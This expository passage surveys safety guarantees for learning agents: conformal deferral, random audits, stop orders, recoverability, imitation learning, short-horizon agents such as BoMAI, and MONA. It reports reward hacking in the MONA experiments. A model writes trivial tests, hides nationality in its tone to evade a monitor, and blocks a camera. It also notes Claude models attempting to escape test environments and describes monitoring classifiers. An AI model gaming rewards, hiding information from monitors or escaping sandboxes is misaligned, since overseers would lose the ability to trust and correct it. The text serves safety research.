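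That guarantee is an average over questions. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a bound for each case. They find similar past debates, take the share that reached the right answer, and subtract one allowance for chance and another for differences between the debates. With their settings, the allowance for chance is about 0.08 even with 512 similar debates, so the bound cannot exceed about 92%. The bound also requires a valid limit on how much accuracy varies among similar debates. This requirement is close to the local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume.

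### When new cases differ from old ones

These proofs assume exchangeability instead of realizability. Exchangeability concerns how cases arrive, so it can hold even if every hypothesis is false. But the guarantee applies to a night drawn at random, not to the night of the first hard frost. If frost comes once in a thousand nights, the program can be wrong on every frosty night and still be far below the 10% limit. If the designers calibrate in autumn and run the program in winter, the guarantee doesn't apply.

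Exchangeability can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. Engineers often compress a language model to save memory, or change its *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its top answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight models under 12 combinations of these settings and then ran them all under one. When the settings matched, the list contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When they differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst was 50.8%. A designer can calibrate under every combination and use the highest threshold, which restores the guarantee if the combination in use is one of those tested. However, more options then pass, so the program asks more often.

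Agents create a further difficulty because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, their earlier decisions change the situations they meet later. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with shifts that come from an agent's own change of policy. They start with a policy known to be safe enough, such as the mentor's, and a new policy that aims for more reward. The agent gives each action a probability proportional to

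min( new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability ).

Suppose the caretaker switches the boiler off on 10% of mild evenings and sets it low on the rest, while the new policy switches it off on 80%. With β = 2, both options get a weight of 0.2, so the program chooses each one half the time.

To choose β, the method reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy according to how often the agent would now take each action. The agent can calculate these weights without a world-model because it knows its own action probabilities. The method then adds the worst possible loss for the next case and raises β as far as it can without the estimated average loss exceeding the tolerance. The bound has an extra term that depends on how much one record can change β, and it holds only if the mix of situations stays the same.

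Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of designing biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of the agent's proposals became infeasible. Some capped policies did slightly better than the uncapped one, but their tolerances were above 60%. A tolerance that high is reasonable when a failed proposal wastes a test, but not when it destroys a boiler.

### Learning from errors already made

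Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without exchangeability. Their method adjusts a number λ, which sets how boldly the agent acts, after every decision:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t)

Here ℓ_t is the latest loss, between 0 and 1, ε is the permitted average loss, and η is the step size. Suppose the heating program acts alone when its estimated uncertainty, from 0 to 1, is below λ, and otherwise calls. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a night without loss raises λ by 0.001, and a complete failure lowers it by 0.099, which cancels the increases from 99 nights without loss.

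Adding up the updates shows that the total loss over t nights is εt + (λ_1 − λ_(t+1))/η. The total can be far above εt only if λ has fallen a long way. But below some level λ_safe the program always calls the caretaker. If this keeps the average loss at or below ε within K steps, λ can never fall more than Kη below λ_safe. The average loss is therefore at most

ε + [ (λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K ] / t.

If the program starts at λ_safe and K is 1, it can have at most 11 complete failures in 1,000 nights. This holds for any model and any sequence of nights, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof requires that the program has a safe fallback and observes its loss after each decision.

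### One fatal error in a good average

After every uneventful night, the same update makes the program less likely to call. If it starts at λ = 0, then after 1,000 mild nights λ reaches 1 and the program has almost stopped calling. If the first hard frost comes next, the program opens a valve without calling. A wrong choice lowers λ by 0.099, but by then the boiler has cracked. Averaged over the 1,001 nights, this failure is a loss of about 0.001, a tenth of what the designers permitted. If every cold night afterwards also counts as a loss, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the fallback can repair errors.

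Lekeufack and colleagues' own test shows that a good average does not ensure safety. A simulated robot crossed a busy area using recorded movements of pedestrians, aiming to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. In one run it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. It avoided collisions in the three runs with larger step sizes.

Demanding a tiny error rate does not solve this problem. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error below 1%, conformal prediction cannot rule out any option, so the program always calls for help. With a limit of one in a million, the program needs at least 999,999 calibration cases before it can ever act alone. *Conf-Gen* (2026) instead guarantees that at least one of a web agent's several attempts succeeds, as judged by a language model. This is useful if the agent can make its attempts in a simulator, but not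 if the first failed attempt is irreversible.

### Checks at random

Suppose the caretaker reviews each of the program's decisions with probability p before it takes effect, using a fresh random draw each time. An error escapes review with probability 1 − p, so the chance that k errors all escape is

(1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, the chance is 90% for one error, 35% for ten and about 1% for 44. The formula holds for any model, as long as the caretaker recognizes errors when reviewing them and the program cannot predict the reviews.

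Random checks work well against repeated mistakes. Without them, the imitator that opened the bypass on every night below −15 °C could have continued indefinitely. With p = 0.1, an average of nine errors take effect before the caretaker catches one. This may be acceptable for a setting that wastes fuel, but if the first error is fatal, the check prevents it only 10% of the time. The caretaker must also keep reviewing the same share of decisions indefinitely, so the number of reviews grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

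Plaut and colleagues use random queries inside a learning algorithm. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses them to adjust when a language-model agent asks for help. The system estimates how likely help is to improve the agent's answer. It always asks when the estimate reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks with a small probability μ. Without these random queries, the system could not learn that it had wrongly decided to act alone. It adjusts the threshold each time help proves beneficial, and gives more weight to answers from random queries because they represent many similar cases in which it did not ask.

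The aim is to limit how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved its answer. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data, because the only randomness it uses is the system's own. If N is the number of cases where help would have improved the answer, the share in which the agent acts alone exceeds its target by at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ. The most important term is √(8 ln(4/δ) / (μN)). With μ and δ both at 5%, this term is about 0.84 for N = 1,000 and 0.08 for N = 100,000, so the guarantee is very weak until the agent has faced many thousands of these cases.

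In practice the system did much better. Kiyani and colleagues tested it with three language models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. In all 12 combinations of model and task, one family of scoring methods asked for help less often than the model did when it decided for itself, at the same rate of missed help. This is good evidence that a model's own judgment of when to ask could be much better.

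### Accepting correction whatever the agent believes

A designer can also require the program to stop whenever the caretaker orders it to, even if it is 99.9% sure that the caretaker is mistaken. Suppose every hypothesis in the program's class favours opening the left valve, and the caretaker shouts "stop" as the program starts to open it. A program that weighs the order against its beliefs may carry on, whereas one that follows the standing rule will stop. The drawback is that the program must also stop when it is right and the caretaker is wrong.

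The AI company Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a reason for deference whether or not a model can find the flaw in itself.

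However, the constitution describes an aim of training, not a proved guarantee. An engineer can write a stop order into the heating program's code so that it overrides whatever the model predicts, but Claude has to learn its priority for oversight. The same training that might leave Claude with flawed values might also teach this priority imperfectly.

A rule that a program must obey every order to stop also depends on someone giving that order in time. On the night of the frost, the program will still open the wrong valve if the caretaker is asleep, because the rule does not require it to ask first.

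## Recoverable mistakes and bounded horizons

A limit on the average loss is a good guarantee if no single mistake can cause a large loss. Most proofs about learning agents assume some version of this condition. Others assume that the task ends after a fixed number of steps, or that the agent ignores everything after that point. These assumptions are about the world and the agent's goal, not its hypotheses, so they can hold even if every hypothesis is false.

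### Four ways to rule out fatal mistakes

Suppose the heating program must choose between the two unlabelled valves and has no caretaker to call. Four common assumptions make the problem look solvable.

In a *communicating* environment, an agent can get from any state to any other. If the program opened the wrong valve and the boiler cracked, some sequence of the program's own settings would repair the boiler. Neither building A nor building B is communicating, so the assumption excludes the problem without solving it. The assumption also puts no limit on how long the repair takes.

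*Periodic resets* return the environment to its starting state after every episode. If the flats had a new boiler every morning, the program could try the left valve one night and the right valve the next, and the flats would lose at most one night's heating. Assuming such resets is reasonable in a simulator or a video game.

A *bounded cost of error* means that one wrong action never lowers the total later reward by more than a fixed amount. If a plumber can always replace the boiler within 48 hours, choosing the wrong valve loses at most 48 hours of reward, however long the program runs.

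The remaining approach leaves the world as it is and stops counting past mistakes against the agent, as Hutter's lenient standard does. Kosoy points out that some work on episodic learning does this when nothing resets, by counting for each episode only what the agent loses in that episode. Suppose an episode lasts a day and the boiler cracks on the first one. The regret is at most 24 hours of reward that day and zero every day after. After 1,000 days the average regret is at most 0.024 hours of reward a day and still falling, so the program counts as a success even though the flats are still cold.

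Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Anyone who relies on an episodic regret bound should therefore check whether the environment actually resets between episodes.

### An agent that must become optimal tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how much depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. They study *asymptotically optimal* agents. In every environment that a program can simulate, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value available from its current situation, with probability 1. This standard ignores past mistakes, so it is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but they prove that it is still dangerous.

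Their main assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum. They then prove that if a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognize it, the agent will follow every computable policy from that situation infinitely often, for any number of consecutive steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose high pressure in the pipes keeps recurring, but the program opens the left valve only three times.

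1. Imagine a second building that behaves exactly like the real one until somebody opens the left valve for the fourth time. From then on, every reward is 1.

2. A computer program can simulate this second building if it can simulate the real one. The agent therefore has to become optimal there too.

3. The agent never opens the valve a fourth time, so it sees the same things and acts the same way in both buildings.

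4. In the second building, every night of high pressure offers a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. It falls short infinitely often, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

The precedent theorem uses a copy in which an event ends all reward, which makes a pessimistic agent stop. The second building has the opposite effect and forces a curious agent to continue.

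Let E be any event, such as the agent's destruction. Suppose that some policy, followed from a recurring situation, causes E with probability at least 0.001. The agent will try that policy repeatedly, and the chance that E has not happened is at most 37% after 1,000 separate tries and 0.005% after 10,000. So either E eventually happens, or the agent permanently loses every recognizable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to end up in that position.

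The researchers know of three notable agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the result applies to all three even where the No Heaven assumption is false. It does not apply to Hutter's AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and an untested action may give a reward of 1 from some unknown step onward. At the start, trying the untested action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though the action might start giving the higher reward a few steps later. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but not knowing bothered him.

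This result complicates the usual remedy for misspecification, which is to enlarge the hypothesis class. An agent that must become optimal in every member of a very large class has to try every possibility, including fatal ones. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a different goal. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's hypothesis classes contain the true environment and the mentor's policy.

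### What one wrong action costs

Research on imitation quantifies recoverability. Plain imitation, or *behaviour cloning*, trains the program only on nights when the caretaker was in charge. Suppose that, in the situations that arise on those nights, the program disagrees with the caretaker in a fraction ε of hours. If the loss in any hour is at most 1, the extra loss over T hours can be as high as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the hours after it, which the program may spend in situations that the caretaker never let happen. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 100.

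*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a program on the situations its own actions create.

1. Train the program on the caretaker's record.
2. Let the program run the heating.
3. Ask the caretaker what they would have done in each situation the program reached.
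4. Add the answers to the record, retrain the program and go back to step 2.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the caretaker makes every later decision. If the program disagrees with the caretaker in a share ε of the hours when the program is in charge, its extra cost is at most

uTε.

With u = 5 and the same T and ε, this is 0.5 instead of 100.

To prove it, imagine that the program runs the heating for the first t hours and the caretaker takes over for the rest. With t = 0 the caretaker does everything, and with t = T the program does. Raising t by one changes a single decision, which affects the expected cost only if the two disagree, and then by at most u. Adding up all T changes gives at most uTε.

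In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the error of the best policy in the program's class, so the caretaker's policy does not have to be in the class. Suppose the class contains only single-threshold rules for the bypass, which all fail below −15 °C. If one night in 100 is that cold, the best rule is wrong on 1% of nights. If a frozen bypass loses two nights of heating (u = 2), the bound over 1,000 nights is 20 nights of heating, plus a constant. This bound holds even if the program never detects that its class is wrong. But if a frozen bypass can ruin the boiler for the rest of the period, u is close to 1,000 and the bound is about 10,000 nights, which is useless because the period has only 1,000.

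This dependence on u is unavoidable. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small worlds: one where the mentor can recover from a mistake in one step, one where recovery takes k steps, and one where it is impossible. DAgger's extra loss grows as kTε in the second world, but in the third the extra loss of every method can grow as T²ε. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that where one mistake can add a loss proportional to T, an error rate of κ in a single state can produce a total loss of order κT², even if the mentor answers questions interactively. For the loss to grow only in proportion to T, the learner's error rate would have to fall tenfold whenever the task became ten times longer.

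Interaction helps less than researchers had thought when the mentor's policy is in the class, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). The paper studies mentors who always act the same way in the same situation, and imitators that use one rule at every step. Plain imitation with a suitable training loss then has a regret of order H · ln|Π| / n, where H is the number of steps, |Π| the number of policies in the class and n the number of demonstrations. This regret grows only linearly with H, and interactive methods cannot improve on it without further assumptions on the class. Interaction and recoverability therefore seem most valuable when realizability fails, which fits Rohatgi and colleagues' results on plain imitation. Interaction also need not increase the amount of data required, since *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) analyses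 a version of DAgger that needs no more than behaviour cloning, even without recoverability.

A drawback of step 2 is that the program acts before the caretaker corrects it. If it opens the wrong valve during training, the boiler will already have cracked by the time the right valve is recorded.

### Who makes mistakes recoverable?

The constant u depends on the building and the caretaker, not on the program. A landlord can lower u by keeping a spare boiler, and it rises if the caretaker goes on holiday. The program cannot measure u safely, because it would have to make the mistake first.

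An agent can try to predict whether it would recover from a mistake. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) presents an imitator that simulates where its policy would lead and scores how closely the simulated path resembles the mentor's behaviour. The paper tests whether these scores predict an actual return to the mentor's path within 15 steps in a simulated maze. The predictions improved when the imitator looked further ahead. This method could be useful for ordinary detours, but it relies on a learned world-model. If that model is wrong about the left valve, its prediction of recovery will probably be wrong too.

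In practice, developers are mostly responsible for keeping mistakes recoverable, and they try to run their tests where nothing lasting can happen. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Ending an evaluation does not undo such actions.

Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. When Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, it found incidents going back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This safeguard doesn't require the model to detect its own error, but it fails if the classifier misses the attempt.

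### Scoring a policy without a world-model

If a task is short and then starts over, the program can choose a good policy without any hypothesis about the building. The standard method is *importance weighting*. Suppose the program chooses between two boiler settings 20 times a night, and for a long time it makes each choice by tossing a fair coin. To estimate a policy's value, the designers average the reward over only those nights when all 20 tosses matched what the policy would have chosen. This estimate is unbiased whatever the building is like.

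The drawback is that only one night in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, matches. To pick a policy within ε of the best in a class Π, with A actions, H steps and a total reward between 0 and 1, the method needs a number of runs of order

Aᴴ · ln|Π| / ε².

With 1,000 policies, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is about 22,000 nights (60 years) for five decisions a night and about 724 million nights (two million years) for 20.

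Fewer existing records may be enough if the new policy stays close to the one that produced them. If the new policy is at most C times as likely as the old one to take any given action, the number of records needed grows as Cᴴ over H steps, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the "curse of horizon". For C = 1.1, this factor is 6.7 over 20 steps and nearly 14,000 over 100. If the caretaker never takes some action that the new policy requires, C is infinite, just as one new action made the coverage ratio of a learned predictor infinite.

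Choosing by coin toss is also acceptable only if no mistake can do lasting damage. In the two-valve example, the first toss has a 50% chance of destroying the boiler. The method therefore needs resets as well as a short horizon.

### Finding the best policy in a limited class

Importance weighting is part of a line of work that explicitly drops the realizability assumption. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) assumed that the learner can simulate the environment and is looking for a nearly best strategy from a restricted class. They proved that the amount of simulated data needed can be finite even if the environment is infinitely large and arbitrarily complex, and that it grows only linearly with the complexity of the class. But Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it also grows exponentially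 with the horizon.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, ask when a learner can avoid the exponential cost. *Agnostic* means that the class may lack the best possible policy and that the learner has no model of the environment. For some classes, every learner needs a number of runs of order

min( Aᴴ, |Π|, S·A ) / ε²,

where S is the number of states. Each term in the brackets matches a simple method: importance weighting, trying out every policy, or learning about every action in every state. With a long task, many policies and a large world, all three are hopeless.

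Some classes are much easier to learn. Suppose each policy opens the bypass in one state and keeps it shut in all others, and no state can come up twice in a night. In 20 hours the bypass then opens at most once, so only 21 sequences of actions are possible instead of 1,048,576. Jia and colleagues show that the number of runs needed to learn such a class grows no faster than H³, up to logarithmic factors, however many states there are. They generalize this with the *spanning capacity*, the largest number of state–action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at any one step of any deterministic world. A small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning from a reasonable amount of data if the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. It is not sufficient if the learner has to play each episode from the beginning. For that setting, Jia and colleagues construct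 a class with a small spanning capacity where the number of runs needed still grows faster than any polynomial, and they identify an extra condition on the class that prevents this.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a simple environment may not help. In one example, a single fixed way of sampling states would cover everything that any policy does, to within a constant factor, yet every learner that starts with only a policy class needs exponentially many samples. Li also shows that a mentor's advice avoids the extra samples required by a large spanning capacity only if the mentor's policy is in the class. DAgger is also limited by the class, because when no policy in it imitates the mentor well, ε is large and DAgger's bound guarantees little, even if some policy in the class would earn a high reward.

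Another option is to assume something about the shape of the problem. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes, roughly, that any policy far from the best in the class can be improved by a small change.

These results do not require realizability, but they give a weaker guarantee, which is that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in its class. If every policy in the class opens the bypass at −18 °C, even the best one freezes it.

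### An agent that plans only to the end of the episode

A short horizon can also be part of the agent's goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an idealized agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. An episode ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only.

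The box and the short horizon depend on each other. Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Gaining money or influence outside would therefore not increase that reward. Unlike most arguments for safety, this one does not weaken as the agent becomes more capable.

A separate human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and is more likely to do so when the agent expects to learn more from it. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the expected number of mentor-led episodes grows no faster than the square root of the total number of episodes. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as its mentor. As with Mentee, the proofs assume realizability.

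The safety argument also depends on the agent's beliefs. BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model. If that model wrongly linked the current episode's reward to later events outside the room, the agent would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues specify the class of world-models and the prior, add an assumption, and conclude that the agent is probably unambitious in the limit. A misspecified class could therefore undermine this guarantee too, although the locked door would still prevent the agent from acting outside the room before the episode ends.

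### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that looks only one step ahead will not do anything useful that takes several steps, unless its reward already accounts for the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine the two. An ordinary reward-seeking agent chooses the action that maximizes

reward now + expected reward later.

A MONA agent maximizes

reward now + approval,

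where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base it on what actually happens afterwards. A MONA agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives the agent a reason to influence its current state, reward and approval, but no reason to influence its later states or rewards. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions its designers would not want, when no single action would have been enough.

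The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the code did not influence how it wrote the tests. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on a separate set of good tests.

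In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The designers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's finances with suspicion, and the monitor did not penalize this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's hardly changed.

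The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push two boxes in. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval did the task properly. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, so the designer had to find one long enough to make up for poor approval but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

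These experiments are small, and two of them had only two steps, but they are good evidence that the horizon matters, because the supervision was the same in both conditions. They also show that the benefit is easily lost. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the outcome after a frozen model finished the job, the agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summary.

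MONA does not prevent a harmful trick that takes a single step, such as code that stores the expected answer to each test. It also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. Removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the trained model has no long-term aims, since it may have acquired them another way.

### Harm that appears after the horizon

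A program with a limited horizon can cause harm that its calculation leaves out because the harm comes later. Suppose that running the boiler hotter adds 0.05 to the reward every night but wears it out after 300 nights, and that a normal night earns 0.9. Over 1,000 nights, a program that plans one night at a time gains 15 in the first 300 nights and loses 630 in the remaining 700, even though each choice is optimal over its one-night horizon. A proof that treats each night as independent of the last will not reveal this problem, because wear on the boiler carries over from night to night.

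The same gap exists in BoMAI's sealed room. Cohen and colleagues hope that such an agent could propose groundbreaking medical research. If a proposed treatment impresses the operator but harms patients ten years later, the agent still receives full reward, so it has no incentive to cause or avoid that harm.

Planning further ahead would account for the worn-out boiler, but it brings back the problems the short horizon removed. Importance weighting over 1,000 nightly decisions between two settings would need about 10³⁰¹ runs. A longer horizon also gives an agent more opportunity for multi-step tricks like blocking the camera. Under MONA, the caretaker could instead disapprove of the hotter setting, if they know it wears out the boiler.

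Short horizons also rule out good plans. Flushing the pipes might cost one night's heating and then save 0.05 a night, so it would break even after 18 nights. A program that plans one night ahead will never do it. With MONA, the program will flush the pipes if the caretaker understands why this helps, but the most surprising plans remain out of reach. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA agents to be able to outperform people, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one.

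## What the mentor must know and be able to do

MONA works only if its overseer can tell a good step from a bad one, and almost every other guarantee also depends on some ability of the mentor. *Mentor coverage* is the assumption that the mentor has shown, or can supply when asked, an acceptable action wherever the agent may need one. This combines several abilities, and a real caretaker may have only some of them. For example, a caretaker may know which valve to open but be asleep when the agent asks.

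### Five demands on the mentor

| The mentor must | Guarantees that depend on this |
|---|---|
| have met the situation already | plain imitation; a predictor trained on the mentor's records; the imitator that stops when its validators disagree |
| act safely when the agent hands over | Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent; Golden Handcuffs; the conservative imitator; the familiarity rule of Plaut and colleagues; conformal thresholds; Kosoy's delegative agent |
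| sometimes choose the best action | Kosoy's delegative agent |
| recognize danger in the agent's plan | random reviews; orders to stop; MONA |
| respond in time | every method in which the agent calls, or a person checks its action, before the action takes effect |

Some of these theorems, including those in Golden Handcuffs, hold whether or not the mentor acts safely, but they don't prevent the mentor from causing harm. With a reckless caretaker as mentor, Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem still implies that the agent will probably not be the first to crack the boiler, but the caretaker may crack it in the first week, so the tenants still need a safe mentor.

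Most of these agents aim only to match their mentor, so the proofs about them do not require the mentor ever to choose the best action. Kosoy's proof does, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy.

The mathematics barely accounts for how long the mentor takes to respond. In Kosoy's model, calling the mentor is an action the agent can take, and the mentor's choice affects the world in the same step, as if the agent had made it. The proofs about the other deferring agents also assume that the mentor responds within a single step. This setup doesn't cover a caretaker who needs 20 minutes to reach the boiler room when the pipes will burst in 10.

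### The ε-sane advisor

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of Kosoy's idea, describes an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward, and a mentor who knows both. Its theorem required the mentor to choose the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent see the reward and requires only that the mentor be *sane*. Kosoy's 2019 paper works out this version for worlds with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

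Let Q⁰(s, a) be the highest long-run average reward still obtainable after taking action a in state s. A mentor is *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state s:

- every action the mentor might take has the highest Q⁰(s, a) of all the actions available there
- with probability greater than ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

The first condition means the mentor never enters a trap. The second allows a fairly mediocre mentor. Suppose the boiler has five settings, none of which can do lasting damage. A caretaker who picks the best setting on 11% of nights, and one of the other four on the rest, is 0.1-sane.

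However, never losing any long-run reward can be hard. Suppose a slow leak gives the boiler a one-in-a-million chance each hour of bursting beyond repair. Waiting an hour before fixing the leak lowers the long-run average very slightly, so a caretaker is sane by this definition only if they fix it at the first opportunity, every time.

### When the delegative agent acts alone

The program starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each pairing a world-model with a mentor-model that is ε-sane in that world. The program is given the reward for each state but not how its actions change the state. The designer picks an interval of T steps and a cut-off η.

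1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and plans to follow a policy that is optimal under it. It picks a policy whose actions the mentor would take with probability greater than ε.
2. At each step, it looks up the mentor's behaviour in every surviving hypothesis. If all of them have the mentor sometimes taking the planned action in the current state, the program takes it. Otherwise it calls the mentor.
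3. It updates the posterior on the new state and, after a call, on the mentor's action.
4. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If this includes the one it was following, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and calls if there is none.

As long as the true hypothesis survives, any action that passes the test is one the real mentor sometimes takes. The real mentor never enters a trap, so the action is safe.

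Suppose the program has two hypotheses about the unlabelled valves. In one, the building is A and the caretaker always opens the left valve. In the other, the building is B and the caretaker always opens the right valve. Neither valve passes the test, because for each there is a hypothesis in which the caretaker never opens it. The program therefore calls the caretaker, whose choice of valve rules out one hypothesis. On the next frosty night, the program can open the correct valve itself.

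The number of calls is limited because each one is informative. When the program calls about a planned action, hypotheses with at least η of the posterior have the caretaker never taking it. The hypothesis behind the plan also has at least η, and has the caretaker taking it with probability greater than ε. The caretaker's choice is therefore evidence for one side or the other. Kosoy proves that a call provides on average at least

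η · ln( 1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1) )

units of information, while the program has only ln N to learn in total. For N = 10 and ε = 0.1, this allows about 60/η calls, or 6,000 if η is 0.01.

A larger η means fewer calls but makes the program more likely to discard the true hypothesis. If each hypothesis is equally likely to be true, the chance of this is at most η(N − 1), or 9% in the same example. Lowering η to 0.001 cuts this bound to 0.9% but allows about 60,000 calls.

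### How long the horizon must be

Kosoy's final bound uses one more quantity, t̄, which measures roughly how many steps' worth of reward a mistake can cost when it is not fatal, averaged over the hypotheses. Let |A| be the number of actions and H the effective horizon, and let

R = [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1) / H ]^(1/4).

If the designer chooses η and T to suit the horizon, the program's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, is below C · R for some constant C. The probability that it ever makes more than K calls is at most

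C · ( R + (1/K) · [ N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + |A|)³ · H ]^(1/4) ).

With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, five actions and t̄ = 10, the quantity divided by H in R is 10⁶ × 2.30 × 15 × 11, or about 380 million. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1 per step. If C is 1, the bound is therefore uninformative until the horizon exceeds 380 million steps, which is over 43,000 years for a program that acts once an hour.

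Reducing the bound to 0.1 per step requires a horizon 10,000 times longer, or 3.8 trillion steps. The chance of more than 6.3 million calls is then at most about 20%. Even 6.3 million calls would be fewer than two per million steps, so the theorem describes an agent that eventually needs very little help.

The mentor's skill has a fairly small effect on these figures. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the 380 million becomes 2.7 billion, but if the number of hypotheses rises from ten to 1,000, the 380 million becomes about 10²¹. In this theory, a caretaker who rarely picks the best setting raises the figures far less than a long list of possible buildings does. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a summary of the work, acknowledges that its models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions", but reports Kosoy's view that they capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

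### The true pair must be on the list

The theorem applies to the N hypotheses the program starts with, so one of them must pair the real building with the real caretaker. If every hypothesis places the program in building A, the left valve passes the test and the program opens it without calling the caretaker.

The program can fail even with the right building on its list if it is wrong about that building's caretaker. Suppose the wrong valve cracks the boiler only one time in ten. In building B, the caretaker once opens the left valve by mistake, and the boiler does not crack. Under the hypothesis for building B, the caretaker never does this, so the hypothesis's probability falls to zero and only building A remains. The program then opens the left valve itself on every frosty night, and after ten such nights there is a 65% chance that the boiler has cracked.

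The observations may also contradict every hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires a division by zero, and Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything, such as assigning the hypotheses equal probabilities again. A cautious designer would have the algorithm call the caretaker instead.

### Silence in the records and ignorance on the spot

The records may contain no nights below −15 °C because there have been none. The caretaker may still know what such cold does to a bypass, in which case one call gives the program the right answer. If the landlord installed a heat pump last week and the caretaker has never seen one, the records also contain nothing about it, but a call produces only a guess. The program cannot tell from its records which case it is in.

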